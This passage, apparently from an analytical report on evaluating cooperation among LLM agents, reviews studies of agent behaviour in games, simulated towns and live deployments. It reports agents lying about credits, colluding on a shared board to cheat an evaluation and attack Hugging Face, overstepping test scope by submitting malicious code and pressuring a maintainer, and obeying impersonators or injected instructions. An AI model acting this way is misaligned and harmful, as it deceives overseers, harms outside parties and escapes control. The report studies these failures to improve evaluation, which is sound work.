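| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the clearest contrast. o3 teams were nearly perfect once the software did the sharing, so they could evidently ask and submit. Flash agents had the opposite problem. They shared readily when the software made the requests for them, but did poorly when they had to make their own requests. GPT-4.1-mini did badly whether the software handled the sharing or the asking.

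The private notes that agents wrote each round support this diagnosis for o3. Its notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage 39 per cent of the time, while those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The notes aren't a direct record of why an agent acted, and in the prompt's example they come after the actions, so some may justify a choice already made. One of o3's notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But a sender keeps its copy of what it sends, so o3 didn't need to wait. Some of what looks like unwillingness may therefore be a misunderstanding of the rules.

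The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. When requests were automated, its output fell from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, and GPT-5-mini's halved. Automatic requests only save agents the trouble of asking, so they shouldn't harm a willing and able team. The automation must have changed something else as well, perhaps by sending the agents too many messages. Withholding can't explain why o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95 per cent without automatic requests. Just 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, even though they came from runs in which it averaged only 27 tasks.

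### Matching the remedy to the failure

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit protocols help models that lack competence and small incentives help models that withhold cooperation. Their results for o3 fit this well, since the incentive nearly tripled its output and helped much more than the protocol did. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from the protocol, as we would expect if they had trouble carrying out the task.

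GPT-5-mini fits less well, because it is classed as a model that withholds but gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol does more than aid competence, since one of its three lines instructs agents to send what others request. A model that wrongly thought it should bargain might change its behaviour after reading that line. An evaluator therefore can't infer the cause of a failure from the remedy that helped.

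Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding information from the agents. The effects ranged from a 15 per cent fall for Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the margin of uncertainty, to a 114 per cent rise for GPT-4.1-mini. That rise was from 12 tasks to 25, still far below 204. The change removed other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's memory of its own private notes together. It could have worked by reducing rivalry or by shortening the record that the agents read, as in the experiments on history length.

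### Stabilizers that take the choice away

Choosing a stabilizer requires knowing which failure it is meant to fix. Reminding agents of their goal is one of the most common stabilizers, but it would probably have done little for o3, because the prompt it received each round already included the instruction to maximise the system's revenue and cooperate. A checklist, on the other hand, might help a model that forgets to submit finished tasks.

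A company could also easily build automatic sharing, for instance as a database that all its agents can search. A team on o3 would then reach 95 per cent, slightly better than the 89 per cent for a team on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the software automated the requests instead, the ranking would reverse, with o3 at 15 per cent and Gemini at 99. Compared with the baseline, automatic sharing adds 78 percentage points for o3 and 10 for Gemini, an interaction effect of about 68 points.

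An evaluator who tested only the version with the database would not see that o3 tends to withhold information, because the database takes that decision away from the model. This may be good enough for the company, as long as the database contains everything the agents need to share. The tendency could still matter when an agent notices something that isn't in any database, such as a mistake in a colleague's plan, and has to decide whether to mention it.

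If competence was the only problem, a stabilizer that fixes it shows more accurately how willing the agents are to help. To check whether it was, evaluators can count how often agents answer requests and how often they submit tasks that are ready, instead of looking only at total output. An unanswered request isn't always a refusal, though, because several agents may hold the same piece of information. Under the protocol, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate fell from 108 per cent (it had been sending information unasked) to 79 per cent, while its output rose slightly.

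The baseline comes closest to measuring a model under a minimal scaffold, although the agents have a record of past messages, actions and notes. Comparing the eight baselines estimates how models differ under one scaffold. Comparing the protocol or the automation with the same model's baseline estimates the effect of changing the scaffold. The bonus changes the payoffs but not the scaffold, so it measures the effect of a new environment.

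When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents, the scripted team's output almost doubled, to 400 tasks. The Gemini 2.5 Pro team's output rose from 161 to 293, but the DeepSeek-R1 team's stayed at a little over 80. A stabilizer that works for ten agents may not be enough for twenty.

### How a rule can make selfish agents cooperate

A designer can change the situation agents are in instead of changing the agents themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two agents, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and a public goods game in every possible combination of partners. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its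 own points.

In games played once with no added rule, all the newer models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about a fifth of decisions.

A contract can change this without making any model less selfish. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The payoffs become (A's points first):

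| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. If a model defected before to earn the most points, it should now cooperate for the same reason.

Mediation lets players delegate their move to a mediator. Suppose the mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 points for delegating, 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating directly. If B defects, A gets 1 point for delegating or defecting and 0 for cooperating directly. If B cooperates directly, A gets 3 points for delegating or defecting and 2 for cooperating directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and if both players delegate, both cooperate.

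Repeating the game relies on the threat of retaliation instead. With these payoffs, the threat works only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and the prompt gave it as 0.8. Reputation is similar, except that players meet a new partner each round and can see that partner's record.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that, under mediation or contracts, rational players can reach in equilibrium the payoffs of any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome when the original equilibrium is mutual defection. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with a detailed enough record, if further rounds are likely enough. But it also remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. Selfish agents can therefore cooperate under these rules, but the theorem doesn't establish that a given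 model will.

### What the models did with each rule

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The first column of results averages over all combinations of partners. The second comes from a calculation in which higher-earning models gradually become more common, as they might if users kept switching to the most successful agents.

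| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None, one round | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

All these rules can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences must come from how the models handled them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some rules are easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives openly, and under mediation an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a record and guess what it implies. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, and they did worse when the record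 was more detailed.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version and the group voted on which to use. A weak model may therefore have benefited from a stronger partner's proposal, whereas a group of only weak models would have had to rely on its own.

A single model's score can be a poor guide to how cooperative it is. With no added rule, GPT-4o cooperated most and had the lowest score, −0.132, because the others exploited it. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. This is possible because contracts move points between players. The group's average score is a better sign of cooperation, since these transfers cancel out.

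Selection raised the scores under repetition, mediation and contracts by changing which models the agents were likely to meet, without altering any model. A model that cooperates only with reliable partners looks more cooperative when it meets more of them, although its disposition is the same.

These models defected almost every time in single games, but this is weak evidence that they are selfish by nature, because the prompt had told them to maximise their own points and defecting does that. In the simulated company, o3 withheld information even though it had been told to serve the group. Both results would lower a cooperation score, although only the second looks like a failure to follow instructions.

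*CoopEval* tests models under a fairly minimal scaffold, so comparing them under one rule estimates the difference between models under that scaffold. Comparing rules varies the environment, so none of the five quantities quite covers that comparison. In the notation used earlier, it is C(m, s, e₁, p) − C(m, s, e₀, p). Repetition and reputation also change part of the scaffold, because they add a record of past rounds to the prompt.

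An operator that can enforce contracts might care more about this difference than about what its agents do without them. But it can rely on the cooperation only where the contracts apply. The experiment also doesn't show how contracts would work for agents with long memories, reminders and tools, since Tewolde and colleagues leave scaffolded agents to future work.

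## Long-running populations and agents in real use

Agents with long memories, reminders and tools have run for weeks in simulated towns, in a shared online workspace and on private chat servers. These runs resemble deployment more than repeated games do, but they are harder to interpret because researchers seldom changed one thing at a time and the agents kept affecting one another.

### Five towns, one scaffold

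The most controlled of these studies, *Emergence World*, ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The town has more than 40 locations and follows New York's time and weather. All five copies had the same roles, rules, tools and starting conditions. Four of them each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed those four models.

Every agent also had the same three kinds of memory: a searchable log of events, a diary of its own summaries, and a record of its relationships with other agents, including how much it trusted each one. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and earned more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on the grants. They could also give credits away or steal them, so an agent's survival depended partly on the other agents.

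For each town, the table shows one run that the researchers chose as representative. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. Deceptions are statements that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the simulation's records.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
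| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The crime totals come from the company's blog post on *Emergence World*. The research paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not the post's 352, and neither document explains the difference. The paper also gives two figures for one agent's arsons, 28 in a table and 56 in the text. These discrepancies are too small to overturn the large differences between towns, but they may affect the small ones.

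### Few crimes, some fraud

A low crime count doesn't show that agents are cooperating. The ten GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they cast no votes, neglected the actions they needed to survive, and were all dead within seven days.

The Claude agents were much more active. They passed 12 measures on the first day and eventually cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Of those votes, 98 per cent were in favour, although the prompt told every agent not to vote for everything. This could be real consensus or a habit of agreeing, and the vote count alone isn't enough to tell which.

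The Claude town also had the most verified deception. All 18 cases were resource fraud, in which an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. The researchers excluded 11 more false statements from the town because the agents had made them in declared experiments on how others would react.

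The count of 18 frauds in the Claude town overstates the number of separate lies, because a message sent to five agents counted five times. All 29 flagged statements in that town came from about six episodes. The count also covers a much longer period than Grok's. Ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, which gives 0.12 frauds per agent-day. The Grok town died out within about four days, so its four frauds come to roughly 0.1 per agent-day. Claude agents therefore didn't clearly lie more readily than Grok agents, but they did exploit one another's willingness to help, and the crime count didn't include this at all.

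Ranking the towns by gifts would produce yet another order. Agents in the mixed town each transferred an average of 4.44 credits per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the Claude town. Some of these transfers may have been payments rather than gifts, and seven of the ten agents in the mixed town died despite them.

### What changed when the models mixed

The mixed town had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. *Emergence World* measures the share of each model's actions that broke the rules, and compares the mixed town with the town where every agent ran on that model.

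| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Grok's agents broke the rules much less often than in the all-Grok town, in 10 of 2,277 actions rather than the roughly 105 expected at that town's rate. The researchers think that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Another possibility is that fewer of their neighbours hit back. In the all-Grok town, one agent punched another on the first evening, the other punched back within the same minute, and chains of retaliation continued for the rest of the run.

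The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of partners from the effect of roles. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist, while the 4.6 per cent is an average over all ten roles in the all-Grok town. It would be fairer to compare them with the agents there that had the same three roles. Roles may well matter, since the intelligence specialist committed nine of the ten violations, and its role description included the advice to "take what you can".

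The reported worsening of the Claude agents is based on far less evidence, only 3 violations in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three in a single episode on day 10, when it threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice.

In the all-Claude town, the agent in Kade's role had no violations in 1,826 actions, compared with Kade's 3 in 4,122 in the mixed town. These counts are compatible with no change in the underlying rate. If the mixed-town rate had applied in the all-Claude town and each action were independent, the chance of seeing no violations there would have been about 26 per cent. If the three violations are counted as one event, because they belonged to a single episode, that chance rises to about 64 per cent.

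Even a real increase in violations wouldn't show that Kade's disposition had changed. The same model could have been disposed to retaliate in both towns but had no reason to in the all-Claude town, where nobody burned down homes. The company's post on *Emergence World* instead suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

### Does safety belong to the population?

*Emergence World* concludes that safety needs to be a property of the whole ecosystem, not just the model. The Grok result gives this some support, because the same model with the same scaffold behaved very differently among other agents. But in the mixed town, where all four models shared one population, the Gemini agents still broke the rules about ten times as often as the Grok agents and a hundred times as often as the Claude agents. An agent's behavior therefore seems to depend on both its model and its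 partners.

The paper attributes high crime to the model, which fits poorly with the conclusion about ecosystems. The single-model towns can't show that the model caused the crime either, because replacing the model there also replaces all of an agent's partners, so m and p change together in C(m, s, e, p).

The researchers describe the mixed population in two opposite ways. They explain Grok's improvement by referring to a "low-violation majority", but describe the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. The idea of influence predicts very little if the same neighbours can count as a good or bad influence depending on the result.

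The three Gemini agents broke the rules at very different rates. Flora did so in 7.8 per cent of its actions, the other main offender in 3.1 per cent and the third agent in 0.6 per cent, even though the third agent's role explicitly encouraged physical confrontations. All three had the same model, scaffold and town, so something else must explain the thirteenfold difference between Flora and the third agent, perhaps their roles or an early quarrel.

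Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which the paper interprets as either saturation or growing restraint. According to the company's post, this coincided with the deaths of seven agents, so crime may have levelled off partly because those agents could no longer commit any.

Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) calls an enterprise AI startup, sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that safety depends on the system around the model. It has released the prompts and logs, which lets other researchers check its analysis and run different ones.

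### Why ten agents are not ten observations

Agents in the same town affect each other's behaviour, so a town of ten agents does not provide ten independent observations of a model. For example, one punch can provoke another, and an arson gives everyone in the building a grievance.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. For n agents in one group, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

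where ρ is the correlation between the results of agents in the same group. If ρ is 0, ten agents are worth ten observations. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. If ρ is 1, so that all ten always have the same result, they are worth one.

Nobody has estimated ρ for these towns, and one run per model isn't enough to estimate it. In each single-model town, either all ten agents survived or all ten died. The same result could occur because the model largely determines whether an agent survives or because a few early events decided the outcome for the whole town. Treating every action as a separate observation makes the problem worse, since Kade's one act of revenge would count as three data points and a long brawl as dozens.

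Researchers therefore need to repeat the whole town. If five Grok towns all collapsed and five Claude towns all survived, the evidence would be strong despite the small number. If there were no real difference between the models, five collapses among ten towns would all fall on the Grok side by chance only once in 252 times. The researchers did run each configuration several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, which makes the contrast between collapse and survival more credible than a single run could. But they don't report how many runs there were, and they published figures for only one run of each town, so those figures don't show how much the crime counts vary between runs.

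The same limit applies to other long, open-ended tests. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can't cleanly rank models, because they are run only a few times and results can vary more between runs than between agents. They value these tests for showing what agents can do. *Emergence World* likewise makes no statistical claim about which model is best.

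### What one scaffold leaves open

Because every town used the same scaffold, the results compare the models only under that scaffold. They are strong evidence about the models if the Claude town would stay peaceful and the Grok town would collapse under any reasonable scaffold, but much weaker evidence if a different memory system would reverse the order. We can't tell which is true from these five towns alone. In the simulated company, automating a different half of the exchange reversed the ranking of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

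Several features of this scaffold could plausibly affect crime. Agents need influence, which declines over time, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, alongside a warning that physical violence is criminal. According to the arson tool's description, agents should use it only if their character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The researchers included these tools to create moral dilemmas. A model that plays its assigned character enthusiastically might therefore commit more crimes here than it would in an office, where violence does not bring influence.

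Memory may also have prolonged the feuds in the Grok town. The scaffold puts each agent's tensions with others into every prompt, so agents are repeatedly reminded of old attacks. In the experiments on history length, a longer record often reduced cooperation, though the size of the reduction differed greatly between models.

Some settings changed along with the model. The Grok agents ran on a version without reasoning, and each model used its developer's default settings for sampling and context length. In the repeated games, turning written reasoning on or off sometimes changed cooperation by more than 90 percentage points. Because the runs were long, the researchers chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

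A useful test would be to rerun just the Claude and Grok towns with one change to the scaffold, such as omitting the relationship record or no longer rewarding punches with influence. If crime fell sharply in the Grok town and stayed at zero in the Claude town, the crime in the original Grok town would have depended on an interaction between that model and the scaffold.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a project that tracks AI capabilities, runs the AI Village, where agents built on different models have their own computers, email, a group chat and a shared goal that lasts one to three weeks. Past goals include setting up merchandise stores and raising money for charity. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village started with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight. It has no fixed design to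 compare against.

Each session begins with a prompt that includes the goal, recent messages and the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, it summarizes it. Over time, the organisers have also added automatic nudges for idle agents and a way to search the Village's history to keep the agents stable. The nudges proved necessary with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly promised progress and then stopped 80 minutes early. Even with the search, agents still tend to rediscover lessons they have already written down.

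The agents often cooperate too readily. When the organisers offered a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, one agent suggested a worldwide art project and another scaled it down to a scavenger hunt. The others praised every idea and added to it. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. It failed because it had grown too large, though the conversation would have scored very well on a test that counted supportive replies.

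Cooperation was more fragile in a programming project with a secret saboteur. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was the saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but some agents couldn't find it, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group no longer trusted the record, even though it was correct.

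In the same project, the agents voted out a participant called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". If that agent later refused to work with Claude Code, the refusal would be reasonable given that false memory, and a measurement of the agent's cooperation would reflect the memory file more than the model.

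Summaries also distorted the group's dealings with outsiders. The agents had built a benefits eligibility tool, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite rejection. They recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

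Kozobarich attributes these failures partly to compressed memory, which keeps conclusions but loses the doubts attached to them, and partly to agents treating agreement as evidence. Both explanations fit the logs, but neither has had a controlled test, since no second Village ran the same models with a different memory system. The number of agents, the hours, the models and the stabilizers have also changed over time, so any of these could explain a difference between the early and the current Village.

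### Agents with email accounts and few restrictions

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to messaging, tools and memory files. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, shared chat channels and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, and they could rewrite their own instructions. People prompted most of the agents' actions.

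The clearest case of cooperation involved the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira. Doug had learned to download research papers, and its owner asked it to teach Mira. The first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked the machine. Mira reported the problems, and Doug suggested alternatives, one of which worked. As in the cooking game, neither agent could gain at the other's expense, so the case is evidence of skill at cooperating but not of willingness to cooperate.

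In another case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira agreed to the same request. When the two agents later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira, without being asked, that the researcher seemed to be probing their systems. Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files. An evaluator who scored only the conversation would credit Mira with a commitment that it might not be able to keep in its next session.

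Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. To check, they asked the chat account whether it was genuine. Each then took the other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the account in question.

Some of the most serious failures involved memory. A researcher changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already seen suspicious requests from that person, it checked the account's ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel without that history, it accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the agent and the false identity stayed the same while the visible history changed. Losing the history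 made the agent more compliant, when less cooperation would have been better.

Memory can also preserve a bad influence. One agent stored a link to a set of rules that it had written with a researcher who wasn't its owner. The researcher later edited the rules, which led the agent to try to shut down other agents and remove people from a chat server. The agent refused about half the time at first, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Sharing useful information is normally cooperative, but here it extended the researcher's influence to a second agent.

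Other failures depended on permissions and missing tools. An agent that had no way to delete a single email reset its whole local email program instead, which cut off its access to the mailbox and left the email on the server. The same agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone who had no right to see them. A permission check could have blocked that transfer regardless of the model's disposition. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such engineering gaps from deeper problems, such as a model's inability to separate instructions reliably from other text, which better permissions would limit but not fix.

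The study searched for vulnerabilities, so it gives no failure rates. The setup also departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The failures are therefore good evidence of what can happen in a loosely protected deployment, but they don't show how often it happens or how the same models would behave in a more restrictive one.

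### Cooperation that nobody arranged

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, unlike the agents in these towns and workspaces, which were all supposed to meet. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

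METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This was often because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others. In a public goods game, giving something up for the group's benefit counts as cooperation. Here the group's aim was to cheat the evaluation, so a higher cooperation rate would have meant more harm.

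A test of a single agent would not have detected this behaviour, because an agent that is really alone has nobody to contact. The test could still have revealed a willingness to cheat. The evaluators believed that each agent had no partners, so they were wrong about p, and examining the model's weights or the scaffold's code would not have been enough to reveal the mistake. A test of a small group might also have missed the behaviour, because most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board.

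The 1,200 agents also aren't 1,200 independent signs of a disposition to collude, because those that arrived later found a board already full of messages, plans and requests for help, and their decisions depended on what the first few agents had done. To estimate how often such a group forms, researchers would need to start many separate groups under the same conditions and count how many produced a board.

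## Which safety claims each measurement supports

A detailed account of one group of agents supports claims about that group. Companies and regulators usually want to make broader claims, such as that a model is cooperative or that a market full of agents will be safe. Those claims depend on whether results from one setup hold in another.

### Do bare-model results carry over?

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same test questions to six leading models from February 2026, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy could then revise. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, answered them in separate calls and combined the results. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, misjudged refusals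 and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. None tested cooperation, since each was a single question with no other player.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 and 75.0 per cent with the first two scaffolds, and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. The type of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variance, while the choice of test explained 15.1 per cent. But on the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

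Both findings can be true because the 0.5 per cent reflects each scaffold's average effect over all models and tests, where opposite changes cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, the average change under map-reduce was 0.4 points.

Effects on yes-or-no results also look small when reported as a share of variance. If 74 per cent of answers are safe, the variance of single answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four averages above is about 0.0009, less than half a per cent of that. Map-reduce's 7-point drop still means about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

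Part of that drop came from a change in the test. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question into smaller ones, it usually left out the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of the bias and truthfulness questions, four models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. A memory summary that omits the payoffs could change a cooperation test in the same way.

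The critic scaffold reduced accuracy on some questions, which its average didn't show. The second copy was prompted to look for unsafe or biased answers. On bias questions, the share of correct "unknown" replies rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the passage didn't contain the answer, but accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when it did. A stabilizer that encourages agents to cooperate might likewise make them cooperate with partners who exploit them, and a test with only friendly partners wouldn't detect this.

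### Rankings that depend on the harness

Agents that use tools show larger differences. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 simulated work tasks in which a user asks for something harmless, but a document, message or other untrusted file contains an attacker's instruction. It reports three runs of every task for each combination of model and harness tested, or 384 runs per combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

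| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

MiniMax M3 was the safest of the four models in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. Moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot cut the attack rate by 42 points for GLM-5.2 and by 4 for MiniMax M3. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every harness, though it nearly tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes. A comparison that holds in three harnesses is much better evidence about the models than one from a single harness.

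Recognising a risk didn't reliably protect an agent. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2 per cent of runs, and attacks succeeded in 54.7 per cent. Those figures add up to 146.9, so both happened in at least 46.9 per cent of runs.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found equally uneven effects with 50 harmful chemistry requests. When they made the requests directly, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help at least once in three tries on 2 per cent of them. Inside a harness called DrugAgent, it did so on 72 per cent. Another harness, STELLA, left the rate the same or slightly lower for all four models tested, and DrugAgent made no difference to GPT-6-Luna. But under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, all five harnesses made GPT-6-Luna less safe. These studies are about misuse and attacks, so they can't show how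 large the effects on cooperation would be, but they do make it unsafe to assume that there are none.

### What a model says and what it does as an agent

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agent went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

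AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The agent also frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

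The model's direct answers were therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do. The reason is less clear, but the agent may have treated its targets as unreal or used that idea as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Direct answers are also a poor guide in a cooperation test that asks a model whether it would break a promise. Finding out whether it does requires a run in which it would benefit from breaking the promise.

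### "This model tends to cooperate"

A claim about behaviour across many setups requires both the average and the lowest cooperation rate over a stated set of scaffolds, history lengths, games and partners. A single rate can't support it, whether it comes from a bare prompt or a stabilized run.

The model's developer is in the best position to make a safety claim about the model, because it can test every version before release and many deployers will build on the result. The evidence could support a claim such as "Across these 12 scaffolds and four games, the model cooperated in at least 70 per cent of decisions in every combination." This is narrower than calling the model cooperative, but other people can check it. It does not cover scaffolds that differ in kind from the 12 tested.

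Combining everything into one safety score would lose most of this information. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to use the score in deciding whether to release a model.

### "This product cooperates"

A deployer can make this claim after measuring the rate with the product's own scaffold, permissions and oversight, against the kinds of partner it will meet. Neither the developer's results for the model nor the deployer's results for an earlier version are enough. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the system instructions, the tools or the logic that coordinates them changes. They also recommend continuing to test the model without the harness, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness comes from the model or the harness.

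*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that a system built to serve human customers becomes part of a larger group of agents once a customer sends an agent instead. A negotiating product tested only with people would then be untested with a large share of its partners.

If people approve some of the agent's actions, they are part of the deployed system too. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. Suppose a product's agents would break agreements in 5 per cent of cases without review. If reviewers stop four out of five of those violations, the product breaks agreements in 1 per cent of cases. If the workload doubles and reviewers stop only two out of five, the rate rises to 3 per cent, even though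 the agents haven't changed.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows why a safety claim should state the configuration tested. AISI had switched on internet access and tested without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally available models. The rate of 9 in 43 runs therefore doesn't estimate how often a product with those safeguards would do the same, and a test of that product couldn't have shown what the agent would do without them.

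### "It will still cooperate if its memory or reminders fail"

To support this claim, a deployer has to make those parts fail during a run and see what happens. The rate with everything working can't support it, and neither can the bare model's rate, although the latter may look like a natural substitute.

Suppose a reminder stops working after 300 rounds. By then, the agent and its partner have a long record of cooperation, which may keep them cooperating. An agent that never had the reminder might have spent those 300 rounds retaliating, so the bare test could make the failure look worse than it is. It could also make the failure look too mild, for example if the partner had learned to trust the agent with more than it would trust an agent with no record.

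The kind of failure also matters, because an agent whose memory is empty may ask its partner what they agreed, while an agent with a false memory has no reason to ask. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever parts of a system meet. These faults include corrupted outputs, delayed responses, contradictory tool results and helper agents that stop responding. Evaluators would then measure whether the whole system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

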